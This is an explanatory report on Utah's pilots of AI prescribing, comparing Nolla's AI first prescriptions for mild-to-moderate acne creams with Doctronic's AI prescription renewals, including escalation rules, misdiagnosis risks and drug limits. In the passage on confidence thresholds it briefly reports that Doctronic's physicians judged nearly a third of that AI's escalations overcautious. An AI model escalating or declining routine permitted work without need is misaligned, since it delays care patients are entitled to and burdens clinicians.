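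A pathway pairs a set of patient findings with a treatment. In an invented example, one pathway might call for a retinoid cream if a patient has mild acne with mostly blackheads and isn't pregnant. Another might call for a gel of benzoyl peroxide and an antibiotic if the acne is moderate and inflamed. The AI would decide which description fits the woman in Provo, and that pathway would determine her treatment.

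If the approved pathways are sound, an AI that can only choose among them can't make some of the errors that a general-purpose chatbot writing prescriptions freely could, such as inventing a drug, getting the strength wrong or combining two products that nobody should use together. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the outside clinicians who reviewed Nolla's proposal included dermatologists.

The design does much less to prevent misdiagnosis. If the AI mistakes rosacea for acne, it can follow an approved acne pathway exactly and still prescribe the wrong treatment. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor and one of the physicians who oversee the pilot, told ASCO AI in Oncology that people are right to worry about medical AI "that nobody can control" and that this program "was built to be the opposite". That is a fair description of how the AI chooses drugs, but it is less convincing about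 how the AI diagnoses patients, because a list of approved treatments can't control the diagnosis.

How much choice the AI has also depends on the number of pathways. Choosing among three would be little more than reading a chart, but choosing among several hundred, covering different drugs, strengths and schedules, would involve many of the fine distinctions a dermatologist makes. ABC News, KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology don't give the number of pathways or name any drug the AI may prescribe. Those details should be in the proposal attached to Nolla's contract.

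Nolla also has not said publicly which model it uses, and it is unclear whether a single model does the whole job. One model might grade the photographs while ordinary software looks up the matching treatment in a table written by people. The AI would then have little part in choosing the treatment. It would have a larger part if the model compared several suitable pathways.

Nolla can personalize treatment only within the approved set of pathways, so the "personalized treatment plan" it promises is less open-ended than it sounds. Nolla Health gave the reasoning for this approach in the App Store listing for an earlier app, *Nolla Acne*, where it called acne treatment medically "a solved problem" and said the difficulty is finding the right treatment for each person. If that were entirely true, good pathways and accurate sorting of patients would be enough, but Nolla plans its follow-up on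 the assumption that some patients won't improve.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can hold Nolla to this limit, since Nolla can't amend its proposal unless all parties, including the state, approve the change in writing. Nolla would need that approval to accept patients from age 13, which Fadul told KSL he would like to do if the data support it. It would also need approval to add birth control to the Utah pilot. Fadul said the company was exploring birth control, which it does not currently prescribe. Some birth control pills treat acne, but KSL doesn't make clear whether Nolla wants to offer them for that purpose or as contraception.

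### What the AI still has to judge

The AI first has to establish that the patient has acne. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes the app as diagnosing acne, and Nolla lists diagnosis among its services. Most people who download an acne app probably do have acne, so the AI's task is closer to checking a patient's own diagnosis than to identifying an unexplained rash. The difficult cases are patients who mistake another condition, such as rosacea or infected hair follicles, for acne.

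The pilot covers only mild-to-moderate acne, so the severity score helps determine whether the AI may treat the patient at all, as well as which treatment she gets. If the AI scores severe acne as moderate, it treats a patient it should have sent to a physician, and she gets a cream when she may need tablets. If it scores moderate acne as severe, she loses some time and a Nolla clinician spends time on a case the AI could have handled.

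The AI also has to turn away people with mild acne who shouldn't use a particular drug. The identity check can establish a patient's age, but neither it nor the photographs can show whether she is allergic to an ingredient or pregnant, in which case physicians usually avoid retinoids. That information has to come from the questionnaire, so a patient who misunderstands a question could get a drug she should avoid.

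The AI must then hand over the case if it can't "confidently select a treatment", according to the summary that Responsibility2nd reposted. That is weak sourcing for an important rule, and the contract's wording may differ. Such a rule depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. It would catch a blurry photograph or a patient who falls between two pathways, but it would miss a case that the AI has confidently misread.

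Somebody also has to set the confidence threshold, and a higher one sends more patients to physicians, which makes the service slower and more expensive to run. Doctronic's physicians, for example, thought almost a third of its AI's escalations were overcautious. Nolla's threshold isn't public. Nolla would need an amendment to lower it if the proposal specifies a threshold, but may be able to adjust it without an amendment if the proposal mentions confidence only in general terms.

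### When a physician takes over

Several accounts of the launch describe situations in which a case goes to a human, or in which a human at least looks at it:

| Situation | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The acne is severe or the case is complex | A physician takes the case | Sunil |
| The AI can't "confidently select a treatment" | A physician takes the case | Responsibility2nd |
| The patient needs a drug that isn't topical | Nolla's clinicians decide, without the AI | KSL |
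| The treatment isn't giving the results she wants | One of Nolla's clinicians takes over | KSL |
| The patient has a question or a worry | She can message a physician at any time, at no extra cost | ABC News |
| The patient has a side effect | A physician reviews the case, even in the last stage | ABC News |

"Complex" is the vaguest of these triggers. It could cover pregnancy, scarring, a second skin disease or taking many other drugs, and the rule would have little effect unless the proposal defined the term.

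Patients whose cases are escalated may be able to stay with Nolla, which has its own clinicians. Fadul said licensed providers are available through telehealth around the clock. They can consider drugs the AI can't prescribe, such as tablets. Messaging a physician is free, but it's unclear from the company's statements whether $4.99 also covers full treatment by one.

The message button is the only safeguard in the table that works when the AI hasn't noticed a problem, but it depends on the patient noticing one and deciding to write. She probably would if her face were burning, but might not if she had rosacea and assumed the cream needed more time.

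### When the treatment fails or irritates the skin

Patients have weekly check-ins after they start treatment. Fadul told KSL that patients who are doing well "keep moving along", while those who aren't getting the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians".

This suggests that the AI doesn't switch a patient to another drug by itself when the first one fails. It may still be able to change the treatment if a preapproved pathway includes a second step, such as a stronger cream after a set number of weeks. The older Nolla Acne app offers to "adjust treatment plans as needed", but its listing doesn't specify who makes the adjustment, and the Utah contract doesn't cover that app.

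It makes sense to give these cases to a clinician because acne that doesn't respond to a standard treatment is harder to treat than average, and it may not be acne. Once physicians no longer check prescriptions in advance, a failed treatment could be the first occasion for a physician to consider the patient's diagnosis before choosing her next treatment.

The AI needs a rule for when slow progress counts as failure, but Fadul's description doesn't include one. Topical acne drugs usually take six to twelve weeks to work, so nearly every patient could report little improvement at the first few check-ins. Escalating all of them would defeat the purpose of the service.

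Retinoids and benzoyl peroxide often cause dryness, redness and peeling in the first weeks, and dermatologists commonly respond by having the patient use the product less often, adding a moisturizer or changing the drug. A weekly check-in is frequent enough to catch most of this irritation. But the public accounts don't make clear whether the AI may tell a patient to use her cream every other night or must leave even that small change to a physician.

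In the third stage, physicians will review only a sample of cases, but Nolla has promised that they will also review every case with a side effect. That review may come after the AI has responded to the patient. A patient with a painful reaction can reach a physician sooner by messaging one herself.

The AI may also continue a treatment that is working. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the pilot covers refills of topical acne drugs as well as first prescriptions. If these refills include renewals, Nolla's AI, unlike Doctronic's, could eventually renew a drug that it had started itself, for a patient whose case no physician had considered beforehand. Doctronic's patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology mention no such limit for Nolla.

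### What happens to the photographs

The service collects pictures of patients' faces and their medical histories. Under the contract, Nolla may not sell, lease or license user data, health information or metadata derived from them. It may share data with pharmacies and treating providers as far as they need it to fill a prescription or deliver care, with technical contractors that work on its behalf, and with anyone the patient expressly chooses.

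Nolla may advertise products to patients in the app if it clearly labels the advertisements and discloses any business relationship with the seller. This matters more for acne than for most conditions, because cleansers, moisturizers and sunscreens are obvious products to sell alongside a treatment plan. A patient could easily mistake an advertised cleanser for part of her treatment if the label were hard to see.

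One of the privacy rules may make the AI harder to check. Nolla can give data to outside auditors the Office has vetted, but it must first remove identifying details from individual patients' records. Federal health privacy rules count a full-face photograph as an identifying detail, so auditors checking whether the AI graded a face correctly may have to work from cropped images or from scores they can't verify. The Office can change this requirement in writing.

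### Use and results since the launch

The 12-month pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. It therefore most likely started on 5 October 2026, which is also when KSL reported that the pilot began.

Neither Nolla nor the state seems to have published any figures on use or outcomes in the two months since then. The state should already have some, because Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL that Nolla submits monthly reports on the number of patients served and any outcomes observed. The Office also meets with each company monthly to review the data, and it expects quarterly reports to come with a public report or announcement. On that schedule, the first public figures would be due around January 2027.

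The numbers Nolla does advertise predate the pilot. They include the 50,000 patients abroad and its claim that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. The Nolla Acne app has an average rating of 4.9 from about 3,700 users, but that measures how much people like an earlier product, not how many had clearer skin or needed a physician to change their treatment.

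## What does a first prescription require that a renewal does not?

A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of treatment, while a renewal relies on those a clinician has already made. Both require checking whether the patient can safely take the drug now.

### The judgments inside a prescription

A physician who starts a patient on a drug makes at least seven judgments, often within minutes and without separating them. The table shows who makes each judgment in the two Utah pilots once physicians no longer check every prescription in advance. Until then, the AI only makes proposals.

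| Judgment | Doctronic renewal | Nolla first prescription |
|---|---|---|
| What does the patient have? | The original clinician decided; the AI asks the patient to confirm it | The AI, from photographs and answers |
| How severe is it? | The original clinician; the AI asks about symptoms and whether the drug works | The AI, which scores the acne |
| Should she have treatment? | The original clinician; the AI decides whether treatment can continue | The AI, within limits on age, severity and complexity |
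| Which drug, at what strength? | The original clinician; the AI can't change either | The AI, from preapproved pathways |
| Can she take it safely? | The AI, from her answers and pharmacy records | The AI, apparently from her answers alone |
| What should she know about it? | Mostly the original clinician and the pharmacist | The AI's treatment plan, the pharmacist, and a physician if she sends a message |
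| When should someone reassess her? | The contract limits each renewal to 90 days and requires periodic visits to a clinician | The program has weekly check-ins, and a clinician takes over if the treatment fails |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics", while the Utah Department of Commerce, in a reply to the Medical Licensing Board, said the AI's assessment "mirrors human clinical decision-making". Each describes part of the job. Copying a drug and dose onto a new prescription is clerical, but checking whether the patient can still take the drug is clinical, and that check takes up most of Doctronic's interview.

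A first prescription also requires advice. The eight topics in Doctronic's interview are all questions for the patient, which makes sense if she has taken the drug for months. Someone starting a retinoid cream needs to hear that a pea-sized amount is enough, that she should wear sunscreen, and that early peeling and slow progress are normal. She also needs to know what to do if she becomes pregnant. Without this advice, she may stop using a cream that was right for her.

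### What an earlier prescription tells the AI

An earlier prescription is evidence that a clinician judged the patient to have a condition, preferred this drug to the alternatives and settled on a dose. If the patient has since taken the drug for two years, an allergy or intolerable side effect would usually have appeared by now, and her clinician would probably have replaced the drug if it didn't work. Mello noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

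Doctronic relies on this argument in a company blog post quoted in Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). If a patient has taken the same blood pressure drug for two years and nothing has changed, Doctronic wrote, renewing it "doesn't require much clinical judgement". That is true, but most of the clinical work is finding out whether anything has changed.

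The AI also learns less from the old prescription than a clinician would from the patient's file. A pill bottle shows the drug and the dose but usually not the diagnosis. The formulary attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic lists two uses for lisinopril, high blood pressure and heart failure, and several for propranolol, including migraine and tremor. The AI therefore has to ask the patient which condition the drug is for.

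Pharmacy records don't fill this gap. They show that a pharmacy dispensed the tablets, but not why, or whether the patient took them.

Unlike a new patient, a patient renewing a drug can compare how she felt before taking it with how she feels now. According to an interview about Doctronic's pilot published by Healthesystems, which manages drug benefits for workers' compensation, structured self-reporting may be more feasible for renewal patients than for those who need a first diagnosis or treatment decision, because renewal patients already know their therapy and symptoms.

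According to the same interview, low engagement, limited health literacy or cognitive impairment can make patients' answers unreliable. Cognitive impairment matters for Doctronic because its formulary includes donepezil and memantine, two drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Some patients who take them will not describe their own health reliably, and a relative may answer the questions instead.

### What a renewal can still get wrong

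A renewal can repeat an old mistake. Suppose a physician diagnosed a man with high blood pressure from a few readings taken in a clinic where he was nervous, though his pressure at home was always normal. Two years later, the AI asks what the drug is for, and he says high blood pressure. It asks whether the drug works, and he says his readings are fine. Both answers support a renewal and give the AI no reason to question the diagnosis.

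The patient's health may also have changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of someone on an SSRI antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can trigger mania in some of these patients. Similarly, a woman who becomes pregnant while taking lisinopril needs a different drug because lisinopril can harm a fetus. Doctronic's AI asks about recent medical events, but the patient has to know about them, remember them and see that they are relevant.

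The Office's memorandum notes that a hospital may discontinue or replace a drug while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy database. If the patient finds the old bottle and asks for more, the label will match the outdated database record. The AI would then rely on her to mention that the hospital had told her to stop.

New interactions are easier to catch, at least between prescription drugs. Spironolactone and lisinopril, both on Doctronic's formulary, can together raise potassium to dangerous levels. The pharmacy database would probably show that a patient takes both, but it would not show over-the-counter ibuprofen, which can raise her blood pressure and strain her kidneys while she is on lisinopril. To find out about the ibuprofen, the AI has to ask what other drugs she takes and get a complete answer.

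According to Medical Economics, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz has argued that the AI is better at renewals than doctors are because it runs checks they skip. He may well be right about physicians who approve requests between appointments. But asking more questions helps only when the patient knows the answers, so it doesn't help much with a wrong diagnosis that she believes or an undetected kidney problem.

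### Two patients side by side

One hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old man in Logan, has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for two years. Another, a 34-year-old woman in St. George, has had red bumps on her cheeks and chin for four months.

A patient taking lisinopril photographs his pill bottle, and the pharmacy database shows the same drug and dose. He reports no dizziness, cough or swelling, no new drugs, and a normal kidney test in the spring. Doctronic's AI renews the prescription for 90 days. The renewal doesn't require deciding whether amlodipine would have been a better choice, or whether he needed a drug at all.

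A patient seeking her first acne prescription has no medication bottle to photograph. No clinician has looked at her skin, and nobody knows how it reacts to retinoids or benzoyl peroxide. She thinks she has acne because her bumps look like it, so Nolla's AI has to determine whether she does before it can look for a pathway.

In one respect, Nolla's AI has better evidence than Doctronic's, because it can see the patient's acne. High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so the man can't tell whether his tablets are working unless he measures his pressure at home. A commentator quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. The woman can check her skin in the mirror and use her weekly check-ins to report what she sees.

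Delays caused by referral to a physician also affect the two patients differently. If Doctronic's AI refers the man and the answer takes too long, he may run out of tablets. Doctronic's blog post warned that people in this position may skip doses, which raises their risk of a stroke or heart attack. If Nolla's AI refers the woman, she goes without treatment for a little longer. An AI that writes first prescriptions for mild acne has more to decide, but it can decline more often because a delay does less harm.

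### What if the bumps aren't acne?

Dermatologists look for comedones, the blackheads and whiteheads that form when pores clog. Acne usually produces them. Several conditions that resemble acne usually don't, so a face with red bumps and no comedones should raise doubts. Other textbook signs help to separate the possibilities:

| Condition | What photographs could show | What questions could bring out | What both could miss |
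|---|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | Redness across the middle of the face, fine visible blood vessels, bumps without comedones | Flushing, burning or stinging, irritated eyes | Redness on dark skin; flushing that fades before the scan |
| Perioral dermatitis | Small clustered bumps around the mouth, often with a clear rim next to the lips | Use of a steroid cream, inhaler or nasal spray | A steroid cream that the patient doesn't think to mention |
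| Folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) | Bumps of similar size, each around a hair | Itching, shaving, recent antibiotics | Whether bacteria or yeast are the cause |
| Drug-induced eruption | Many bumps at the same stage, few or no comedones | A new drug in the weeks before the bumps appeared | Drugs that the patient forgets or hides, such as anabolic steroids |
| Acne with a hormonal disorder | Ordinary acne, sometimes with excess facial hair | Irregular periods, new hair growth, thinning scalp hair | Periods made regular by birth control pills; facial hair that the patient removes |

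Rosacea is a realistic possibility for the woman in St. George, since it often begins after 30. Miiskin, an online skin care company, lists lasting redness, visible blood vessels and acne-like bumps among its signs, with flare-ups after heat, alcohol, spicy food or stress. Five photographs taken within a minute could show the bumps and perhaps the vessels, but not her face turning red after a glass of wine, so the questionnaire would have to include a question about triggers. She could also have both acne and rosacea, so finding a few blackheads wouldn't rule out rosacea.

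The photographs have to be good enough to show comedones, and small whiteheads are hard to see from the front. In a clinic, a dermatologist can stretch the skin and shine a light across it from the side. Nolla's patients take pictures in different lighting, as KSL reported, and this may partly make up for it. But no one can feel for deep lumps under the skin through a photograph, and those lumps can change both the severity rating and the treatment.

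With perioral dermatitis, a rash near the mouth, the history may matter more than the picture. Many patients have treated the rash with hydrocortisone, a mild steroid sold without a prescription. The cream calms the skin at first, but the rash returns when they stop, so they use more. If Nolla's questionnaire asks only about "medications", a patient may not mention a cream bought at the drugstore.

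Folliculitis is harder to diagnose remotely. One form, caused by a yeast that normally lives on the skin, tends to itch, often affects the forehead, chest and back, and can flare after antibiotics. A clinician who suspects it can examine a skin scraping under a microscope. An app can ask about itching and recent antibiotics, but it has to send the patient to someone else to confirm the diagnosis.

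Without pharmacy records, an AI can miss that a drug is causing a patient's acne-like eruption. Prednisone, a steroid on Doctronic's formulary, can cause sudden crops of acne-like bumps. If a patient had taken it recently, Doctronic's AI could find it in the pharmacy database, but Nolla's AI apparently has no such record and would have that information only if she mentioned it. Other common causes include lithium, testosterone and some cancer drugs. For several of these, the patient needs to talk to the clinician who prescribed the drug rather than stop taking it on her own.

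If a hormonal disorder is causing the acne, the AI's diagnosis of acne would be correct but incomplete. The most common such disorder is polycystic ovary syndrome, which can also cause irregular periods, excess hair and difficulty conceiving. Acne along the jaw is sometimes a sign of it, but many women with normal hormones have acne there too. Confirming the syndrome takes a medical history, often blood tests and sometimes an ultrasound. Without that workup, a cream might clear the patient's skin while the disorder went unnoticed.

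Doctronic's formulary lists polycystic ovary syndrome as one of the uses of metformin, so a woman with the diagnosis could ask its AI to renew her prescription. The AI would only need to confirm a diagnosis that a clinician had made. If a woman had not been diagnosed, Nolla's AI would have to detect possible signs of the disorder from a few answers and refer her.

Nolla's AI would not necessarily miss these conditions. Well-chosen questions could catch many of them, and physicians who diagnose from photographs face the same limits. Neither KSL's report nor ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) lists the questions Nolla asks. For the woman in St. George, a lot depends on whether those questions cover flushing, face creams, new drugs and periods.

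### Does the AI make the diagnosis?

The main argument that the AI now makes the diagnosis is that a clinician does not have to have seen the patient before. After Nolla's first stage, the woman in St. George could download the app and receive a prescription before a physician had looked at her photographs. If she has rosacea, the AI's assessment is the only real chance to catch it in time, because the pharmacist would see an ordinary acne prescription and have little reason to doubt it.

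The AI has to make a diagnosis even if the patient chose an acne app because she thinks she has acne. A dermatologist whose patient says she has acne still looks at her skin, because the patient's suspicion only changes the odds. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who use the app have acne. An AI that accepted all of them would be right 95 times without examining anyone, so its diagnostic skill would show only in how it handled the other five.

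A second objection is that Nolla's AI chooses from a fixed set of options. This limits its control over treatment more than over diagnosis, because the AI still decides which patients enter a pathway.

The restriction makes the diagnostic task smaller. Nolla's AI has to recognize that rosacea and folliculitis aren't acne and hand over those cases, but it doesn't have to tell the two apart. That is much less than a dermatologist does. It is still diagnosis, because the AI has to conclude that acne is present and that other diseases probably aren't.

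The most convincing objection is that two physicians must approve each prescription in advance. As long as they do, it seems fair to say that the AI drafts a diagnosis and the physicians make it. Months before Nolla's announcement, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in pilots that later drop advance approval. A later review can correct a diagnosis, but the patient may already have started the drug.

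So Nolla's AI does diagnose once prior review ends, although it answers only one narrow question.

Doctronic's AI comes closest to diagnosing when a patient reports something new. If the man in Logan mentions a dry cough, the cause may be lisinopril, a cold or heart failure. The AI has to recognize that a physician should look at the case before the man gets more tablets, but it doesn't have to work out the cause.

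### What changed in law, and what changed in practice?

Legally, moving from renewals to first prescriptions was a large step. Doctronic's permission covered only renewals, as the law firm Quarles emphasized in its newsletter *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Nolla's agreement allowed first prescriptions, but only for that company and one service.

Utah's telehealth law requires a provider to establish a diagnosis and identify any reasons not to use the treatment before prescribing it. A provider who has no existing relationship with the patient generally may not diagnose or prescribe based only on an online questionnaire or a patient-supplied medical history. Under Doctronic's contract, its AI counts as complying with these rules as long as it follows the agreed workflow.

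That is a fairly modest concession for a renewal, because a clinician has already made a diagnosis. For a first prescription, the same rules concern the diagnosis itself, which the AI has to make. Nolla's photographs help because they give the AI information besides the patient's own account.

In practice, the change was smaller, because patients could already get acne drugs without visiting an office. Nurx's *Acne Treatment Online* describes a service in which patients send in their acne history and a few photographs, and a medical provider reviews them and prescribes treatment if appropriate. Nolla Health's earlier acne app also used scans to track patients' skin, while its clinicians wrote the prescriptions. Nolla Derm will feel familiar to patients who have used either service, but its software may read the photographs and issue the prescription before a clinician sees them.

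In the first stage, Nolla's AI does not issue prescriptions without prior review, and patients get more physician review than one would expect from an ordinary online service. According to ABC News, this stage lasts at least four weeks, and the company needs written approval from the state to move on. If the pilot began on 5 October, the AI could not have prescribed without prior review until about 2 November. Companies can take much longer to reach that point than the law requires, as Doctronic's long first phase shows.

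## Why was the step limited to topical treatment of mild-to-moderate acne?

Utah and Nolla limited the first test of AI first prescriptions to a common condition with standard treatments, and to drugs that seldom cause lasting harm if prescribed by mistake. Both have given these reasons in broad terms, but neither has publicly explained every limit, so the reasons given here for excluding a particular drug or age group are partly inferred from medical knowledge.

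### The reasons on record

In its launch post, quoted by ABC News, Nolla described acne as "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". Zaid Fadul, Nolla's medical advisor, told KSL that the company began with acne because topical drugs treat it well.

A year earlier, BeautyMatter's coverage of Nolla's funding round called acne a "highly visual, data-rich condition." That makes acne a good fit for Nolla's software, which reads photographs, but it is unrelated to safety.

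The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies a general rule to clinical proposals: the more harm a wrong answer could do, and the harder that harm is to undo, the less willing it is to test the product. It requires more evidence as the risk rises. Because starting a treatment carries more responsibility than continuing one, the Office set these limits for Nolla:

- The AI may prescribe only "first-line, low-risk topical therapies". The Office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples.
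- The AI may not order oral systemic drugs, oral hormonal drugs or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug best known by its old brand name, Accutane.
- The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't explain why it set each limit. Its contract with Nolla restricts the company to the services in Nolla's proposal, but that clause contains no medical reason for the restriction.

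The state's physicians may have influenced the limits, but the record doesn't show how. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June cover a long discussion of AI in medicine without mentioning acne. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association told the members that there should be guidelines on what AI can do now and that it should move into other areas slowly. A pilot restricted to acne creams fits that advice. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the Board, raised the more basic objection that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

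### How severe is "moderate" acne?

The Office's cutoff uses the Investigator Global Assessment, an overall rating that a clinician gives after looking at the whole face. Versions differ slightly. One that is common in US drug trials has five grades:

- **0, clear:** no acne.
- **1, almost clear:** a few blackheads or whiteheads and at most one small inflamed pimple.
- **2, mild:** some blackheads and whiteheads and a few inflamed pimples.
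- **3, moderate:** many blackheads and whiteheads, some inflamed pimples and at most one small nodule (a firm lump deep in the skin).
- **4, severe:** many pimples of both kinds, and sometimes a few nodules.

Nolla's AI must hand over anyone who scores above 3.5. Clinicians give whole numbers on this scale, so for them the rule would exclude only grade 4, severe acne. Software can also give fractional scores, and a patient who scored 3.4, almost halfway between moderate and severe, would stay with the AI. The Office separately excludes "nodulocystic" acne, which should rule out some of these patients.

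The American Academy of Dermatology's 2024 guidelines rate each drug rather than prescribing a fixed recipe for each grade. In practice, treatment under them looks roughly like this:

| Severity | Usual treatment | Are topical drugs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Benzoyl peroxide, a topical retinoid or a combination | Usually |
| Moderate | A combination of topical drugs, with an oral antibiotic or, for some women, a hormonal drug if needed | Often |
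| Severe | Isotretinoin, or an oral antibiotic together with topical drugs | Rarely |

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence makes a similar distinction, recommending 12 weeks of a topical combination for mild-to-moderate acne and allowing oral antibiotics to be added for moderate-to-severe acne.

The guidelines suggest a reason for combining the two limits, although the state hasn't given it. An AI that can prescribe only creams and gels can often provide all the treatment that mild-to-moderate acne needs, but it would undertreat most patients with severe acne.

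Some patients who need a physician can still fall within the severity limit, because the score covers only facial pimples, not scars or distress. The Academy treats both as reasons to consider isotretinoin, even when the acne doesn't look severe. A woman with grade 3 acne and fresh scars would therefore meet the limit and still need a physician, although Nolla's rule for "complex" cases might apply to her.

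### How the topical drugs work

Acne begins when oil and dead skin cells plug a pore. Bacteria multiply behind the plug, and the skin around it becomes inflamed. Most topical drugs act on only one or two of these steps, so dermatologists often combine them. The table lists the main topical drugs in general use and is not Nolla's formulary.

| Drug | What it does | Usual harms | Prescription in the US? |
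|---|---|---|---|
| Benzoyl peroxide | Kills bacteria and helps clear plugged pores | Dryness and stinging; bleaches towels and clothes; rarely, a serious allergic reaction | No, for most products |
| Retinoids (adapalene, tretinoin, tazarotene, trifarotene) | Keep dead skin cells from plugging pores and reduce inflammation | Redness, peeling, sensitivity to sun; precautions in pregnancy | Yes, except adapalene 0.1% |
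| Antibiotics (clindamycin and others) | Reduce bacteria and inflammation | Mild irritation; resistant bacteria; very rarely, severe diarrhea | Yes |
| Azelaic acid | Reduces bacteria, plugs and dark marks | Stinging and itching; occasionally lightens dark skin | Yes, at the higher strengths |
| Clascoterone | Blocks male-type hormones in the skin, which reduces oil | Redness and dryness; in some trial patients, a temporary effect on the adrenal glands | Yes |

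The Academy strongly recommends benzoyl peroxide and topical retinoids, but only conditionally recommends azelaic acid and clascoterone. It also advises against using a topical antibiotic alone.

Topical acne drugs fit the Office's rule because little of a typical acne cream gets into the blood, and most side effects appear on the skin, where the patient can see them. If her face burns, she can stop using the cream and usually recovers within days.

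A cream can still carry risk, however. Dermatology Times described Isoclear, a topical version of isotretinoin made by compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. The company presents it as an option for people who hesitate to take the capsules, including women who could become pregnant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review compounded drugs for safety and effectiveness before sale, so Isoclear lacks the decades of evidence that Nolla cites for acne treatment. The Office's ban on isotretinoin doesn't specify capsules, so it seems to cover the topical version too.

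### What would the excluded drugs require?

Four kinds of systemic treatment do much of the work in more severe or stubborn acne. Each has risks outside the skin:

| Drug | Main risks | Tests and precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin | Severe birth defects; raised blood fats; liver problems; possible effects on mood | Federal safety program, pregnancy tests, contraception, blood tests |
| Oral antibiotics, such as doxycycline | Stomach upset, sunburn, resistant bacteria | Usually no blood tests; a course of limited length; physicians generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy |
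| Spironolactone | High potassium, irregular periods, possible harm to a male fetus | Contraception; potassium tests for patients with kidney disease, older patients and those on certain other drugs |
| Combined birth control pills | Blood clots, stroke, raised blood pressure | A blood pressure reading and questions about smoking, migraine and past clots |

Isotretinoin is the acne drug with the clearest reason to be excluded. It can clear acne that nothing else has helped, but even a short exposure during pregnancy can cause severe defects of the brain, heart and face. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients must enroll in iPLEDGE, a federal program to prevent such exposure. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Rolls Back Some Requirements for Isotretinoin-Containing Treatments for Acne*, the FDA is loosening some of the program's rules and will use discretion in enforcing pregnancy testing until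 the new version begins. Even with looser rules, the program would require far more than a questionnaire.

The step was probably limited to topical treatment in large part because Nolla's AI can't do some kinds of monitoring, although this is an inference. It can't measure potassium or blood pressure, or detect a liver problem from a photo of a patient's face.

The need for monitoring can't be the whole reason for excluding oral drugs. Most healthy adults can take a short course of doxycycline without a blood test, and the Academy strongly recommends it, so the Office could have allowed it for moderate acne. By excluding all oral drugs, the Office accepted that some patients the AI may assess will need a drug the AI can't prescribe, but it got a simple rule that an auditor can check by looking at the prescription.

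### Scarring and the cost of delay

A wrong treatment decision is also harder to correct when acne is severe, because deep nodules can destroy the tissue around them and leave permanent pits or raised scars. The risk of scarring grows with the severity of the acne and the time a patient goes without effective treatment.

If the AI gives a man with severe acne a retinoid cream, he might use it for 12 weeks before anyone concludes that it has failed, and then wait again for a physician who can prescribe isotretinoin. For someone with a few blackheads, the same 12-week delay could mean only that the blackheads remain.

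Milder acne can scar too, particularly in people who pick at it. The severity limit lowers the risk of scarring but doesn't remove it, so Nolla's weekly check-ins would be more useful if they included a question about new scars.

### Why only adults?

Drug safety doesn't explain the minimum age of 18, because some topical acne drugs are meant for younger patients too. The Missouri Department of Social Services lists a minocycline foam, a topical antibiotic, as indicated for acne from age 9, and nonprescription adapalene is for people 12 and older. Most people who get acne first have it as teenagers, so the age limit excludes the group with the most obvious need.

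Consent and privacy are more likely reasons for excluding minors. A minor usually needs a parent's permission for treatment, so the app would have to verify two people and establish that one was responsible for the other. It would also collect face scans of children. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, a questionnaire for applicants, requires companies to state which "vulnerable populations" can use their product. The examples include minors and pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and the Nolla pilot excludes all of them.

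The age limit makes consent simpler but may make diagnosis slightly harder. Adults are more likely than teenagers to have rosacea instead of acne, and a woman whose acne starts at 30 is more likely to need to be asked about hormones. Pregnancy is also a more common concern among adults.

### More judgment, less at stake

Nolla's AI makes more decisions than Doctronic's, but its mistakes should usually do less damage. In an invented example, one AI wrongly starts 50 of every 1,000 patients on an acne cream, and another wrongly renews a blood thinner for 2 of every 1,000. The acne AI makes 25 times as many mistakes, but most of the affected patients get irritated skin and a delay in getting the right treatment. If one of the two blood thinner patients has a bleed in the brain, the blood thinner AI has done more harm.

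Public Citizen (2026) argued that automating renewals should not be treated as low risk, partly because patients may have overdue lab work or new drug interactions. Topical acne drugs largely avoid both problems. Public Citizen wrote in May, before Nolla's announcement, but its argument is a good reason to think acne would have been a safer place to start than Doctronic's formulary of nearly 200 drugs.

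The Office chose renewals first for a different reason. It explains in its FAQ that the task is narrow and "the safety question is easy to state plainly". That reason concerns how much the AI has to decide. For first prescriptions, the Office paid more attention to how much harm a bad decision could do. Both considerations are sensible, but they can favor different prescriptions. Renewing a blood thinner leaves the AI little to decide, though a mistake could do serious harm, while a first prescription for an acne cream requires more judgment but is less dangerous to get wrong.

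The state has since moved closer to judging renewals by the drug involved. It removed the heart drug flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, from Doctronic's formulary. It also changed the rule for ending prior review. The original contract counted the first 250 cases across all drugs, so uneventful vitamin renewals could have helped end prior review for blood thinners. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the Office must still approve ending the review.

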